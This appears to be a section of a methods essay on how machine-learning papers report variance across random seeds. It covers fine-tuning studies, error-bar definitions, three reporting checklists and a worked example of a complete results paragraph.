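The survey collects recommendations to report the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and confidence interval, along with the individual scores. The individual scores are the most useful because a reader can calculate the rest from them. If two methods share seeds, the reader can also calculate from them how strongly the methods' results are correlated.

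Yuan and Zobel observe that many recent papers report only an average over seeds. They trained five kinds of language model with 100 seeds each, on up to three tasks. In nine of the 11 combinations of model and task, the F1 score had a standard deviation of more than 7.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet researchers have treated differences of under 2 points as evidence of improvement. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 220 runs of each method.

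Failed runs probably account for much of this spread. In a separate experiment that resampled the test items, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 67% on fake news, an average precision of 34% and an average recall of exactly 50%. A model that gives the same answer to every item would get these scores. Yuan and Zobel used one learning rate for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and they justify not tuning with their argument against choosing seeds. That argument doesn't apply to the learning rate, which may have caused the failures.

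Reporting is also weak outside language research. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* covers 1,875 studies that compared models. Of these, 54% did not clearly apply a statistical test or report confidence intervals. Many of the rest described their tests too vaguely to evaluate.

That audit's recommendation that authors state what counts as one observation applies directly to fine-tuning. If a researcher trains with ten seeds on each of five data splits, a statistical test could use the five split averages or all 50 scores. Treating the 50 scores as independent would usually make the standard error too small.

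Even a paper that passes an audit may lack the details a reader needs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes a paper that met the definition of "disclosed" on one item without stating its seeds, its evaluation dates or the software that ran the model, although the item covers all three. The study was a pilot with a single auditor and gives no estimate for the wider literature.

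*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen and Kirkpatrick, 2022) lists the factors that researchers have blamed for irreproducible studies and analyses how each could change an experiment's conclusion, using a comparison of models as its example. A factor's effect on the conclusion is a better guide to what authors should report than whether a run repeats exactly. A study with every seed fixed can repeat perfectly and still reach a conclusion that another data split would reverse.

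### What the checklists require

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejects submissions that don't include its checklist (NeurIPS, 2026). One question on the checklist is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. To answer yes, authors should report this information for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should state which sources of variability the error bars capture, such as the train–test split, the initial weights or an "overall run with given experimental conditions". They should also explain how they calculated the bars and what they assumed, and say whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

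Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, recalls that the 2023 question gave the random seed as its only example of what error bars might cover, and that the organisers added these longer instructions in 2024. Recht complains of "statistics creep" but agrees that it is good to check whether a result is stable.

NeurIPS also advises authors to report two-sigma error bars rather than claim a 96% confidence interval if they haven't verified that the errors are normal. With few runs, 96% would be too high even if the errors were normal. An interval of two estimated standard errors on either side of the average contains the true mean only 82% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

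Authors may answer no if they justify it, and NeurIPS gives the cost of computing as an example of a good reason. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers no and reports results from single runs, on the grounds that repeated pretraining runs are often prohibitively expensive.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports its results as means with one standard deviation over three seeds, "with varying data order and subsampling". This description does not specify whether the initial weights also varied or whether the conditions being compared shared the same seeds.

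ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences on language processing, asks authors whether a result is a single run, an average or "the max across N random seeds". Their answer would reveal the seed tuning that Bethard recommends. Authors must also describe their hyperparameter search, and normally shouldn't tune on the test data.

For error bars, ACL Rolling Review accepts either repeated runs with different seeds or a Clopper–Pearson interval, which reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. An author can therefore answer yes to the question about error bars after a single training run. For the first Greek model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, their figure for sampling error would give an interval from 72.8 to 79.6%, but the model trained with the second seed scored 68.7%, which is below that interval.

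*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning as evidence for a scientific claim. It asks them to report uncertainty estimates and how they calculated them, and notes that uncertainty can come from the training data, the evaluation data or the training process. Kapoor and colleagues consider reporting uncertainty better than relying on statistical tests alone. The checklist isn't intended for research on machine-learning methods, which includes most work on fine-tuning, but they expect some items to be useful there.

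The three checklists compare as follows:

| | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of variation | Authors must state which ones the bars capture | Seeds are one example | Training data, evaluation data and training process are examples |
| Standard deviation or standard error | Authors must make this clear | No specific request | Authors must explain the calculation |
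| Minimum number of runs | None | None | None |
| Fixed or randomised protocol | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Missing information | Acceptable with a good reason | Acceptable with a good reason | Authors and referees decide which items apply |

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review also suggest that authors mention it as a limitation if they did only a few runs.

None of the three recommends one protocol over another, and Kapoor and colleagues deliberately avoid taking sides in methodological debates. This is reasonable for checklists that cover many kinds of research, but disclosure helps only if it is complete. The largest gap is that none of the questions about error bars explicitly covers what stayed the same between runs. NeurIPS asks for data splits and hyperparameters elsewhere, but an author can list these without mentioning that every run shared them.

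The first item in REFORMS, where authors define the population their claim is about, is the most helpful for choosing a protocol. An author who claims that a method works for new datasets but has trained on only one would have to address the mismatch.

Checklists can change what authors do. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of NeurIPS submissions in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce the results, and that over 75% included such materials after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, even though sharing was optional. Better error bars may be harder to achieve, because a reviewer can see at once whether a submission includes code but has to read closely to find out what a "±" means.

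### A results line and its complete version

The following made-up sentence is typical of how papers report a comparison:

> Method A outperforms method B (83.1 ± 0.5 vs. 81.9 ± 0.4, averaged over 5 seeds).

A complete version takes a short paragraph:

> We trained each method five times, using the same five seeds for both. The seed determined the initial adapter weights, data order and dropout. All ten runs used one pretrained model, one train–test split and one set of 2,000 labelled examples. We chose each method's hyperparameters once, from 20 settings, on validation data. Mean accuracy with greedy decoding on the 1,000 test questions was 83.1% for A and 81.9% for B, and the standard deviations across runs were 1.1 and 0.9 points. The mean paired difference was 1.2 ± 0.4 points (standard error over five pairs; 95% t-interval from 0.1 to 2.3). No run failed and we excluded none. The appendix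 lists all ten scores.

Readers can draw very different conclusions from the short version. A reader who takes 0.5 and 0.4 for standard deviations would calculate a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.5 to 1.9 points, which looks like a clear improvement. They are standard errors, and a reader who knows this but doesn't know that the methods shared seeds would get −0.3 to 2.7, which includes zero. The paired interval only just excludes zero, and it applies to one pretrained model, one split and one set of labelled examples.

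Labelling the statistic helps only if the label is right. Zhou and colleagues report a "variance" of 18.22 for the SuperGLUE version of RTE, but their formula takes a square root, so the figure is a standard deviation. Anyone who trusted the label and took the square root again would get a standard deviation of 4.3 points instead of 18.

The wording depends on the protocol. For a fully randomised comparison, the third sentence might read: "Each pair of runs used a new split and a new set of labelled examples, the same for both methods." For the repeated fixed protocol, the author would need to say how many settings of the varied factor and how many configurations of the other factors were used, and how the results were averaged. For example: "We trained with ten data orders at each of 20 configurations of the split, labelled examples and initial weights, and report the average of the 20 standard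 deviations."
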